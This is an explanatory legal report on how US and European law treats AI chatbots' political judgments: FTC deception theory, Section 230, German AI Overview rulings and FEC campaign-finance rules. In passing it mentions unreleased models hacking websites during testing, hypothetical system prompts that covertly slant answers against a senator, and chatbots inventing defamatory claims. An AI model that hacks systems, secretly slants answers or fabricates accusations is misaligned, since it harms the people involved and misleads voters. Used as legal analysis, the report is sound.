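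The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, according to the Federal Register notice. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would bind nobody directly, because it would only announce how the FTC intends to use its existing power. But FTC deception cases often end in a settlement that lasts 20 years, and a settlement about political slant could leave the agency supervising a chatbot's answers through several presidential elections.

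### The demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, and a spokesperson confirmed them the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The incidents included unreleased models hacking websites during testing.

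On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

Neither the FTC nor these news outlets have publicly connected the demands to political answers. The marketing materials that the FTC requested might later help it with the July proposal, which also depends on what companies tell their customers. But if a company misdescribes its safeguards, the agency can pursue that as an ordinary false claim about a product, without any theory of political bias.

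### Federal purchasing and proposed audits

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and it must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and its developer may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules and failed to fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system.

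The order makes an exception for judgments that a user prompts, and a federal employee who asks a chatbot to name the worst senator has arguably prompted one. If so, the order would permit the kind of ranking that Missouri complained about, unless the developer had rigged it.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must write the two conditions into their contracts for language models and obtain basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They must also give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but the guidance does not require vendors to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

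The order and the guidance bind agencies directly and vendors only through their contracts. They do not cover a voter who uses a chatbot at home. But a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers rather than keep a separate government version, so the conditions could still affect what voters read. In the 2025 order, Trump said the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The FTC's proposal, a year later, would introduce some regulation of that kind.

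In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft of a broad federal AI law that would go further by requiring independent audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination by political affiliation. The audit requirement would apply to private companies whether or not they sell to the government. Its effect on how chatbots answer voters' questions would depend on whether general chatbots count as high-risk, and on who decides what an auditor should treat as discrimination.

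### Whether a ranking can be false advertising

Missouri treated the ranking of presidents as a question with a correct answer. Brown replied that no judge would find an objective answer to who the "best president" is, because the answer depends on a person's values. The US cases on ratings support her. In one of them, the Avvo case, the plaintiffs also relied on a consumer protection law.

But a false advertising case needs a false statement about the product, not a false ranking. Suppose a provider advertises that it gives its chatbot no instructions about individual politicians, but its system prompt includes an instruction to play down Vale's achievements because she sponsored a bill to regulate AI. The advertisement is false even if every answer about Vale is a defensible opinion. The judge in the KinderStart case made a similar point about Google's search scores.

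General boasts are much weaker evidence. Gartner advertised its "ultimate objectivity" and still won in court, so a word such as "neutral" may be too vague for a court to test. OpenAI's published figure for political bias in ChatGPT's answers is more precise. If a company published such a figure while its own tests showed a very different result, a regulator would have a conventional case against it.

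Bailey's first two questions, whether Microsoft designed its system to disfavor people for their politics and whether it knew of such an effect, are factual and therefore have a reasonable basis. But the evidence he used to justify asking them is weak. A low ranking for Trump does not show that anyone at the company wanted one, because a model can pick up a slant from its training text or the pages it retrieves. MRC also appears to have asked each chatbot the question only once, which is weak evidence when answers vary.

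A court can remedy a false advertisement by ordering the company to correct it, without changing the chatbot's opinions, but an order to raise a president's ranking would regulate the opinion itself. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general's authority over consumer fraud does not allow him to threaten an investigation to change how a company's product ranks Trump.

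### What would count as neutral

How the presidents in MRC's test compare depends on what one counts. Grok and DeepSeek emphasized policy toward Israel, while Gemini and ChatGPT gave weight to Trump's remarks after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked ChatGPT the question, it cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes and his use of the slur "shylock", according to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri's top lawyer threatens*. MRC pointed to the yearly number of antisemitic incidents, which rose under Biden, from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024.

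Two fictional presidents show how much the weights matter. Each gets a mark out of ten for policy and another for rhetoric.

| | Policy | Rhetoric | Score if policy counts for 70% | Score if rhetoric counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| President B | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

With the same marks, President A wins under the first weighting and loses under the second. No fact about either president settles which weighting is right. Equal weighting is also a choice, and here it would put B ahead by half a point.

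*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, makes the related objection that the FTC's proposal misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Any company that trains a chatbot has to reward some answers over others. When Anthropic rewards its models for treating political viewpoints in equal depth, it is steering them, even though many people would call the result more neutral.

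A regulator also cannot fairly demand equal results. If Vale missed 41 votes and her primary opponent, also a senator, missed three, a chatbot that gave them the same mark for attendance would be wrong. The better test is whether the system applies the same standard to both. A tester can swap the names on the two records and see whether the verdict on each record changes. Researchers have more elaborate ways to measure bias, but this check at least does not require anyone to decide which senator is better.

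Some of MRC's evidence is of this more useful kind. In July 2025 the group asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether various leaders were good, according to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025). DeepSeek called most of them "controversial", "complex" or "subjective", but refused to answer about Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong. One can object to the difference without holding any view of Xi's record. In the antisemitism test, Meta AI put Biden first even though it acknowledged that its search results contained no direct information on his stance. It is fair to criticize the answer for ranking him without that information, whatever place he deserved.

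MRC complained that chatbots answering questions about Charlottesville quoted Trump's phrase "very fine people on both sides" without adding that he had also said neo-Nazis should be condemned totally. Grok included some of that context. Leaving it out resembles citing Vale's missed votes without mentioning the hospital, and a voter could reasonably feel misled. But this problem is harder because people still disagree about what Trump's remarks as a whole conveyed, so a regulator who required one account of them would be taking a side. A chatbot could quote both passages and attribute the competing interpretations to the people who hold them.

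### Officeholders as judges of neutrality

An official who writes or enforces a neutrality rule usually belongs to a party and may want to run again. Missouri's letters show how this can distort an inquiry. Bailey described the case for Trump as a matter of "objective historical facts". His last demand covered answers about the nation's founding and the ranking of only one recent president, Trump, so it would not have applied to a chatbot that ranked Biden last for partisan reasons.

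Bailey also left out the two companies whose chatbots had put Trump first. Platformer pointed out that xAI received no letter even though its chatbot, Grok, had just been calling itself "MechaHitler". A slant in Trump's favor would deceive customers just as much as a slant against him, but Bailey did not ask xAI how Grok had arrived at its ranking. That weakens the possible defense that he was investigating slanted rankings, not every offensive answer.

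The purchasing order appears more even-handed because it forbids partisan judgments of any kind. But the only ideology it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes, so a vendor can easily tell which answers are more likely to lose it a contract.

Supporters reply that elected officials also enforce other consumer protection laws, and few people see that as a reason to stop prosecuting fraud. Companies can challenge an investigation in court, and voters can remove the attorney general who opened it. Democratic attorneys general could use the same statutes to investigate Grok if it favored Republicans. Supporters also argue that without any enforcement, a few companies could slant the information millions of voters receive while telling them it was balanced, and voters could not remove the executives responsible.

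The comparison with ordinary fraud fails because an attorney general gains nothing from a particular odometer reading but may gain a good deal from a favorable ranking of his own party's president. Letting both parties use the power does not solve this. A provider could face one attorney general who considers its answers too hard on Trump and another who considers them too soft, and no ranking would satisfy both.

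The provider would then be tempted to stop ranking politicians, which would bring the United States close to Brazil's result without any legislature voting for it. Copilot had already stopped ranking them when MRC tested it, but Bailey still wrote to Microsoft.

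## Whether platform immunity covers text an AI writes

Platform immunity probably doesn't cover what Microsoft's Copilot writes, because it protects an online service from liability for content that other people supply. In the United States it comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 with message boards in mind. Missouri's attorney general assumed that it covers Copilot's answers when he warned Microsoft that it might lose its immunity if those answers were biased.

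Judges often decide on immunity at the start of a case. If immunity covers the sentence "Prosecutors investigated her for bribery", Senator Vale's suit ends before her lawyers see any internal emails. If it doesn't, the court has to consider who was at fault and what harm the sentence did, and the provider pays its lawyers even if it wins. Free-speech advocates worry that companies will avoid that cost by making their chatbots refuse to discuss politicians. People who want to hold AI companies accountable point out that the victim of a lie on Facebook can sue the user who posted it, but if a chatbot makes up a lie about Vale, she has nobody to sue except the provider.

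Immunity would also make Vale's complaints useless in court. In July 2025 a California court protected a website that had refused to take down accusations even though the user who posted them had agreed to their removal, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* on Eric Goldman's blog. Under that rule, a provider could read the letter from Vale's lawyers, agree that its chatbot had confused two people, and leave the error in place.

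### The test in the statute

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service", which includes practically any website or app, as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service therefore has no immunity for its own statements, and it can be partly responsible for a statement that began with someone else.

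A literal reading of "in part" could eliminate the protection entirely, because every website does something to the material it carries. Courts have usually asked instead whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that required people looking for a roommate to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children. The plaintiffs said this broke housing discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit denied immunity for the compulsory questions but granted it for what users wrote in an open comments box.

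### A quotation, a summary and an invention

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that prosecutors investigated Vale for bribery, and a voter asks a chatbot about her. If the chatbot quotes the article word for word, its provider has a good claim to immunity. An Illinois court held in October 2025 that merely displaying online articles about a man in search results did not make Google their publisher.

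The claim to immunity is weaker for anything the chatbot adds. Fred Frazier, a Texas politician, sued a man who had republished news reports about him, one under a new headline saying that Frazier had been dishonorably discharged from the police. A state appeals court ruled in July 2025 that the man had not established immunity. Goldman criticized the decision because Section 230 can cover verbatim republication. But the headline was new text, and a chatbot that introduced an accurate quotation with "Yes, she is corrupt" would also be adding its own statement.

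Immunity is harder to determine for summaries. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search preview placed a man's name right after the words "indecency with a child" because his lawsuit and a child abuse case appeared next to each other on a web page. The Sixth Circuit granted Google immunity because it had only shortened someone else's text. That same year, in *Kimzey v. Yelp*, the Ninth Circuit protected star ratings that Yelp had calculated from its users' reviews. In 2025, however, a California judge treated the data company LiveRamp as a content provider because it had compiled people's activities into "identity profiles". A chatbot's description of Vale resembles such a profile because it combines scattered facts into a text that nobody else wrote.

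The best way to sort these cases is by who introduced the falsehood. If the newspaper accused Vale and the chatbot faithfully reworded the accusation, the chatbot contributed nothing to what makes it defamatory. But the chatbot introduced the falsehood if the newspaper accused Vale's colleague and the summary swapped the names.

If no article accused anyone, the provider has almost no argument left. It could argue that the chatbot "remixes" what people have written online. One of Starbuck's lawyers replied in the Daily Journal that this argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it. None of the people who wrote the text in the training data made the charge against Vale.

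### AI-written ads and recommended videos

The closest US rulings concern advertising. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam ads on Facebook that used his likeness. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Forrest had alleged that Meta's software optimized the ads' appearance to attract more clicks, and the judge thought this might make Meta more than a carrier of the scammers' material.

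*Bouck v. Meta* went further because AI had allegedly written part of the ads. The plaintiffs lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing ads on Facebook and Instagram. They said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images around an advertiser's message. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg denied Meta immunity. He accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta", as quoted in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* on Eric Goldman's blog. The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar suit on immunity grounds because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads.

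The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost, because of the same argument that had defeated immunity. In June, Seeborg ruled that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, theirs was a securities case, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law. Vale would not have that problem, because any defamation claim requires showing that the provider published the words.

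Goldman suggests one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers a model's output only when it copies text verbatim. That reading would deny immunity even for a faithful summary. The facts support a narrower reading, since the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements itself.

The reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) may matter for chatbots, although the case did not involve AI-written text. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The appeals court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech rather than information from "another" provider, so Section 230 did not cover them.

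In that circuit, a provider that claimed First Amendment protection for its chatbot's verdict on Vale could hardly claim immunity as well. But other appeals courts have granted immunity for recommendations, as the Second and Ninth Circuits did in 2019. The *Anderson* judges also suggested that TikTok might have had a better case if the girl had searched for the video. A voter who asks about Vale is searching, which helps a provider whose chatbot retrieves an article but not one whose chatbot writes its own answer.

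### Why no court has settled it

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) calls the application of Section 230 to generated output an issue of first impression, meaning that courts have yet to decide it. No US court appears to have ruled since then on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answer.

One reason is that AI companies have rarely claimed immunity. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Starbuck*, and Judge Adams, who analyzed the issues as the parties had presented them, took no position on the "murky waters" of defamation by AI. The Georgia court decided *Walters* under ordinary defamation law. Fortune (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, Character.AI had not claimed immunity in the suit over a teenager's death.

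This silence suggests that the companies' lawyers doubt the defense, but they may also have tactical reasons for not raising it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that a company that can win on other grounds has little reason to risk a ruling against immunity. If Google lost on Section 230, plaintiffs would cite the ruling against all its AI products. Google can probably still raise the defense later in *Starbuck*.

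Even a provider that claimed immunity might not get the early dismissal that makes immunity valuable. In both *Forrest* and *Bouck*, the judges treated Meta's contribution to the ads as a factual dispute that they could not settle at the start of the case. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) likewise describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at that stage.

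### The argument for extending immunity

Both legislators who wrote Section 230 oppose extending it to AI-written text. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, told Reason in 2023 that it would not protect what ChatGPT creates. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, has said that it protects services that host and organize users' speech, but does not protect companies from the consequences of their own products. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry or polemics would fall outside the law. These remarks don't bind courts, and legislators' comments decades later are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, but the statute's wording supports them. Eugene Volokh reaches the same conclusion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. In First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section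 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*, he contrasts quoting or linking to other sites with assembling new text.

Some scholars disagree. In *Authorbots* (2023), Derek Bambauer and Mihai Surdeanu argued that Section 230 will protect services built on ChatGPT in many cases, and that this is generally good. Jess Miers, a lawyer who has written widely on Section 230, has argued that a chatbot does nothing until a user types a prompt, and that its output derives from other people's text. On this view, the output resembles the search previews and autocomplete suggestions that courts have protected for years. Supporters of immunity add that only large companies could afford to defend a suit over every disputed sentence.

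The comparison works best when the user supplies the accusation. If a campaign worker types "Prosecutors investigated Vale, turn this into a post", the charge comes from the worker, although *Bouck* suggests that the provider may still be liable for details its system adds. A voter who asks "Is Vale honest?" makes no accusation. *O'Kroley* does not support immunity for the answer either, because every word in Google's preview came from the web page.

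The worry about cost is more persuasive, but immunity is a poorly targeted way to address it. The actual malice standard already protects providers from most suits by politicians, and the law separately protects value judgments. Immunity would add the most protection in suits by private people such as the dentist, who have to prove only negligence and have no public office from which to answer the accusation.

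### Bills in Congress

In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 immunity. The exclusion would have covered any claim based on conduct that involved using or providing generative AI, so a provider might have lost protection even when its system accurately quoted a newspaper. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed a much broader bill. It would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law, giving Congress a deadline to agree on a replacement. This bill too will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Repeal would change little for accusations an AI invents if courts already deny immunity for them. It would matter more for links and quotations. A provider that became liable for repeating a newspaper's mistake might show voters less reporting about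 politicians.

### The European exemption for hosts

The European Union's rule is narrower. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a service that stores information at the request of a "recipient of the service", its term for a user. The protection applies only if the service does not know that the information is illegal or, once it finds out, quickly removes it or blocks access to it. A European host that ignores a valid complaint therefore loses its protection, while an American one usually keeps it. Courts can still order a protected host to stop an infringement, so Article 6 matters most when the victim wants damages.

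The article fits AI answers poorly, though it fits social media posts well. A voter gives the chatbot a question, but she does not supply the answer or ask the company to store it. The people whose web pages the system read did not supply the answer either. According to the act's preamble, the exemption is not meant for information that comes from the service itself.

### The Munich and Berlin rulings

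The Munich Regional Court applied this reasoning in the case of the two publishers that Google's AI Overviews had associated with scams. LG München I (2026) treats the overviews as Google's own content because they began by answering "Yes" to the search, arranged the material under their own headings and advised readers what to do. "Above all", in PPC Land's translation, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source they cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

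Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which search engines must act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. That court had reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that their operators cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because people can use the internet without them and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges also found that exempting Google would leave a gap in the law, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made.

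The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Their lawyers emailed Google on February 2, and used its online form after Google replied that it could not process the email. A search eight days later still produced a similar text. Google eventually replaced it with a text that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, but the court still saw a risk of repetition.

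Four days after the Munich ruling, one of Berlin's two regional courts took nearly the opposite view of the same product (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company objected that Google's AI named cheap imitations when users asked for alternatives to its brands. The court rejected the company's trademark and unfair competition claims. It held that an ordinary user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content, and that third-party publications determine what the overview contains.

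The two outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The perfume company mainly complained that Google had used its trademarks, while the publishers faced accusations that no source had made. The Berlin court also did not decide whether Article 6 applies. But the courts disagree about how readers understand the links. The Berlin court found that the links showed the content came from others, while the Munich court found that they did not relieve Google of responsibility for a text readers could understand without opening them. The Munich court's view is more convincing for political answers, and Judge Durkin reasoned much the same way about the links in Keene's case.

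In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the German law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's statement could lead companies to remove too much. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (2026), Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, citing rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but he does not mention Berlin, so his conclusion is premature. The Hamm court, which based its decision on unfair competition law, has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany may get an authoritative answer before the United States does.

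## Whether an assessment counts as campaign spending or advertising

"Vote for her opponent" is the riskiest of the four sentences about Senator Vale under campaign finance law, though it is probably the safest in a defamation suit. If a chatbot's advice counts as spending to influence an election, the provider may have to report it to the government. If the advice counts as a gift to Vale's opponent, it is illegal, because corporations may not give anything of value to candidates for federal office. Neither rule depends on whether the advice is accurate or fair.

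Vale could start a case herself, because anyone can file a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws. The outcome can range from a letter reminding the company of its duties to a negotiated civil penalty, according to the FEC.

### Contributions, expenditures and express advocacy

A contribution is money or anything else of value that someone gives to a candidate, party or political committee to influence a federal election. An expenditure is money that someone spends for the same purpose, for example on printing leaflets.

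In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court worried that a definition based on purpose alone could cover almost any discussion of politics. For people and groups that act independently of candidates and do not exist mainly to influence elections, it narrowed "expenditure" to express advocacy, meaning words that plainly urge a vote for or against an identified candidate. Its examples included "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject". An FEC regulation also covers wording that a reasonable person could only read as urging such a vote. "Vote for her opponent" clearly qualifies, but "She is among the least effective senators" almost certainly does not, because it gives an opinion of her record without urging anyone to act on it.

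Most corporations could not pay for express advocacy until *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The Supreme Court held that a corporation may spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose a candidate if it acts independently of the candidates. The Court kept the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules. A company that spends more than $250 on independent express advocacy must report it, as a federal court explained in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission*.

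If each answer cost one cent to generate, a provider would reach $250 after 25,000 recommendations. But the FEC does not appear to have said how to count the cost of a chatbot's answer. If that cost included even a small share of the model's training cost, the provider would pass $250 almost at once.

Federal law bars foreign companies, but not American ones, from independent express advocacy. If chatbot answers count as spending, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could break the law by making a recommendation that OpenAI would only have to report.

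Separate rules cover "electioneering communications", which mention a candidate shortly before an election, whether or not they urge a vote. These rules apply only to broadcast, cable and satellite, so they do not cover a chatbot's text.

### Coordination with a campaign

If a company coordinates its spending with a candidate, the law treats the spending as a contribution, which a corporation may not make. The FEC's main rule on coordinated messages excludes most internet content unless someone paid to place it on another person's website, app or advertising platform. A provider does not pay anyone to show answers in its own chatbot, so the rule generally does not cover them.

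The exclusion has limits. In the 2016 election, the political committee Correct the Record worked openly with Hillary Clinton's campaign and treated nearly everything it spent on free online material as exempt. Republican commissioners accepted this, while a Democratic commissioner objected that their reading would "swallow the coordination rules", according to LexBlog's *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy* (2024). In July 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the Republicans' reading because it exempted spending only loosely connected to the posts. If the campaign of Vale's opponent asked a provider to make its chatbot disparage her, and engineers spent a week on it, the answers might be exempt, but the engineers' wages could be an illegal contribution.

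If the campaign instead paid for a place in the chatbot's answers, it would be buying an ordinary political ad and would have to identify itself as the buyer. The European Union has a separate regulation for paid political advertising.

### Voter guides

The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-12* (2015) is the closest official ruling to AI assessments. It approved Ethiq's plan for an app that would ask users about their views, compare the answers with candidates' votes and statements, and give each user a score for every candidate, with reasons. The opinion compared the app to a printed voter guide, which a corporation may ordinarily distribute to the public without making a contribution if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Ethiq also did not have to file reports, because it had promised to avoid express advocacy.

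By the same reasoning, voting advice applications should be safe, and so should a chatbot that tells a voter she agrees with Vale on four of ten issues. But the provider of a general chatbot can't easily make Ethiq's promise, because users can often get the system to recommend a candidate.

A voter guide can also be express advocacy even if no sentence in it says to vote for a named candidate. In 1978 an anti-abortion group printed more than 100,000 copies of a "Special Edition" before the Massachusetts primaries. The headline described it as everything readers needed to know to "vote pro-life". The group marked each candidate's position on three issues with a "y" or "n" and printed photographs only of candidates it favored. It also included a disclaimer that the edition endorsed nobody. In *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), the Supreme Court held that this was express advocacy,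 because telling readers to vote pro-life and showing them who was pro-life in effect told them whom to choose. The group still won, because the Court found it unconstitutional to apply the corporate spending ban to a nonprofit formed to promote political ideas and independent of business money.

A chatbot could make the same kind of recommendation by combining a general instruction with a list:

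| Answer about Vale | Is it express advocacy? |
|---|---|
| "Vote for her opponent." | Yes |
| "Vote for candidates who turn up to work", above a list that marks Vale "no" and her opponent "yes" | Probably, by the reasoning in *Massachusetts Citizens for Life* |
| "You care most about attendance, and her opponent's record is better." | Probably not |
| "She is among the least effective senators." | Almost certainly not |

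Adding "I don't endorse candidates" to the second answer would probably not help, since the group's disclaimer did not help it.

The FEC once allowed a corporation preparing a voter guide to contact candidates only in writing, and then required it to give them similar space and prominence. In *Clifton v. FEC* (1997), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down both requirements in a case brought by an anti-abortion group in Maine. The ruling binds courts in only part of the country, but it is useful to a provider that wants to check facts with a politician's office. An employee could telephone Vale's office about the 41 missed votes, learn that she was in hospital and add this to the chatbot's answers. The call alone would not make those answers a contribution to her campaign.

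Britain used to be much stricter, letting outsiders spend no more than £5 on informing voters with a view to promoting a candidate. Before the 1992 general election, Phyllis Bowman, who ran an anti-abortion organization, had about 1.5 million leaflets distributed that set out local candidates' views on abortion. Prosecutors charged her, and a court acquitted her only because they had brought the charge too late. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the prosecution had violated her freedom of expression. It reasoned that the limit in practice completely barred her from publishing the information, while newspapers remained free to support or oppose any candidate. Parliament raised the limit to £500 in 2000. The judgment would help an AI company fight a limit so low that it amounted to a ban, but the court accepted that a country may limit election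 spending to keep candidates on an equal footing.

### Whether a chatbot is part of the press

American newspapers endorse candidates without reporting the cost, because Congress exempted news stories, commentary and editorials from the definition of campaign spending. If this press exemption covers chatbots, a provider would not have to report the cost of even an explicit answer such as "Vote for her opponent".

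The FEC first asks whether the speaker is a press entity. It then asks whether a party, political committee or candidate controls the speaker, and whether the speaker is performing a "legitimate press function". To judge the press function, it considers whether the material is available to the general public and resembles what the speaker normally publishes. According to a statement published by the FEC, the commission has sometimes described the press-function requirement rather circularly, as whether a press entity is acting as a press entity.

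The argument for including chatbots in the exemption starts with Ethiq, which returned to the commission with a plan to send users political news chosen by an algorithm. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2016-01* (2016) granted the exemption. The commission found that tailoring news to each reader does not make it less journalistic, and that an app is available to the public if anyone may register. The exemption also covers openly partisan websites, and the commission has written that its rules are meant to include "developing technology". A chatbot also answers political questions in much the same form all year, whereas the Massachusetts group lost the exemption partly because its special edition differed from its regular newsletter and went to far more people.

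The case against inclusion also draws on Ethiq, which hired journalists and kept editorial control of their work. Nobody edits a chatbot's answer before the voter reads it. Ethiq regularly produced news and political commentary, while much of a general chatbot's output is computer code and help with homework. Its answers are also hard to describe as a "periodical publication", the phrase used in the statute. Content can matter under state law as well. In *Advisory Opinion 24-05* (2024), Arizona's Clean Elections Commission warned a news website that it could lose protection because of its limited content if it paid for campaign messages. Napoli and Royal (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations* that the FEC should rethink its approach because the line between journalism and political influence has blurred.

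A newspaper's own chatbot would very likely qualify, and there is a good argument that a search engine's AI summary of the news would too. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot, especially when it recommends a vote without citing any reporting.

In February 2025, the FEC unanimously rejected complaints of media bias against National Public Radio and The Washington Post. Two Republican commissioners, Trainor and Dickerson, then wrote in *Statement of Reasons* that ordinary Americans have the same constitutional right as the press to support or oppose candidates. Courts have not gone that far, so a provider cannot safely assume that it has every protection a newspaper has.

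### Complaints that technology companies took sides

The FEC has repeatedly rejected complaints that a technology company helped one candidate. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to New York Post articles based on a laptop said to belong to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The Republican National Committee and others complained that this was an illegal corporate gift to Biden's campaign. Twitter replied that it had applied its policies on hacked material and private information. In its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021), the FEC accepted that Twitter had acted for commercial reasons, not to influence the election.

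All six commissioners voted to reject the complaint, but some had different reasons. Cooksey, in *Statement of Reasons*, was not sure that Twitter had applied a neutral policy, but thought it didn't matter because a publisher covered by the press exemption may be biased. Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, agreed about the exemption and added that a business decision need not be politically neutral, as long as its purpose is not to get people to vote a certain way. In the FEC's *MUR #7832*, the commissioners also voted 6–0 to reject a congressional campaign's complaint against Twitter, but split 3–3 on the proposed explanation.

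Republican committees later complained to the FEC about Gmail's spam filter, citing a North Carolina State University study of the 2020 campaign. The study found that Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican candidates' emails as spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic candidates' emails, while Microsoft's Outlook marked a larger share of Democrats' emails. When the researchers moved messages from Gmail's spam folder to the inbox, its rates fell to 5.3% for Republicans and zero for Democrats, so the filter was evidently learning from what users did. In its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), the commission assumed for the sake of argument that the study was sound and still rejected the complaint. A product can help one party without being a contribution if the company runs it for a genuine commercial reason, and the researchers had found no sign of a deliberate attempt to sway voters.

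This would make it hard for Vale to win with only a test showing that a chatbot usually favors her opponent. She would need evidence of why, such as an internal message from an executive who wanted her to lose. To prove an illegal gift, she would also have to show that the company coordinated with a campaign. Without coordination, *Citizens United* would protect the spending, and the company's mistake would be failing to report it.

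*Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's film attacking President George W. Bush, is a better precedent than Gmail's spam filter, which never tells anyone how to vote. The film reached cinemas months before the 2004 election, and the FEC found that its distributors and marketers were engaged in ordinary commercial activity. A provider could likewise argue that it sells answers to customers' questions and that some customers ask for voting advice. This seems the best defense for a general chatbot, and it does not require the company to call itself a newspaper.

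No complaint to the FEC about a chatbot's written assessment of a candidate appears to be public, though one could exist, because the FEC keeps enforcement matters confidential until it resolves them. *These Democrats Want the FEC To Crack Down on Elon Musk's Grok* (Camp, 2024) reports that in August 2024, after controversies over Grok, seven Democratic members of Congress asked the commission to ban deepfakes of candidates. They were asking for a new rule, not accusing the company of an illegal contribution. That year, Amazon's Alexa gave a user reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declined to do the same for Donald Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why some Republicans think Amazon Alexa is a ‘politically biased hack’*.

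### A commission without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four members to open an investigation, approve a penalty or issue an advisory opinion. On December 7, 2026, it had two members, both Democrats, and the Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, called their confirmation likely. The commission had lost its quorum 19 months earlier, and more than 300 enforcement matters had accumulated. About a third of them were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties.

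With two Republican and two Democratic members, the commission could act again, but only if all four agreed, so a single dissent would block a case about a chatbot. An advisory opinion on voting recommendations would protect providers that followed it, but it would also be hard to get.

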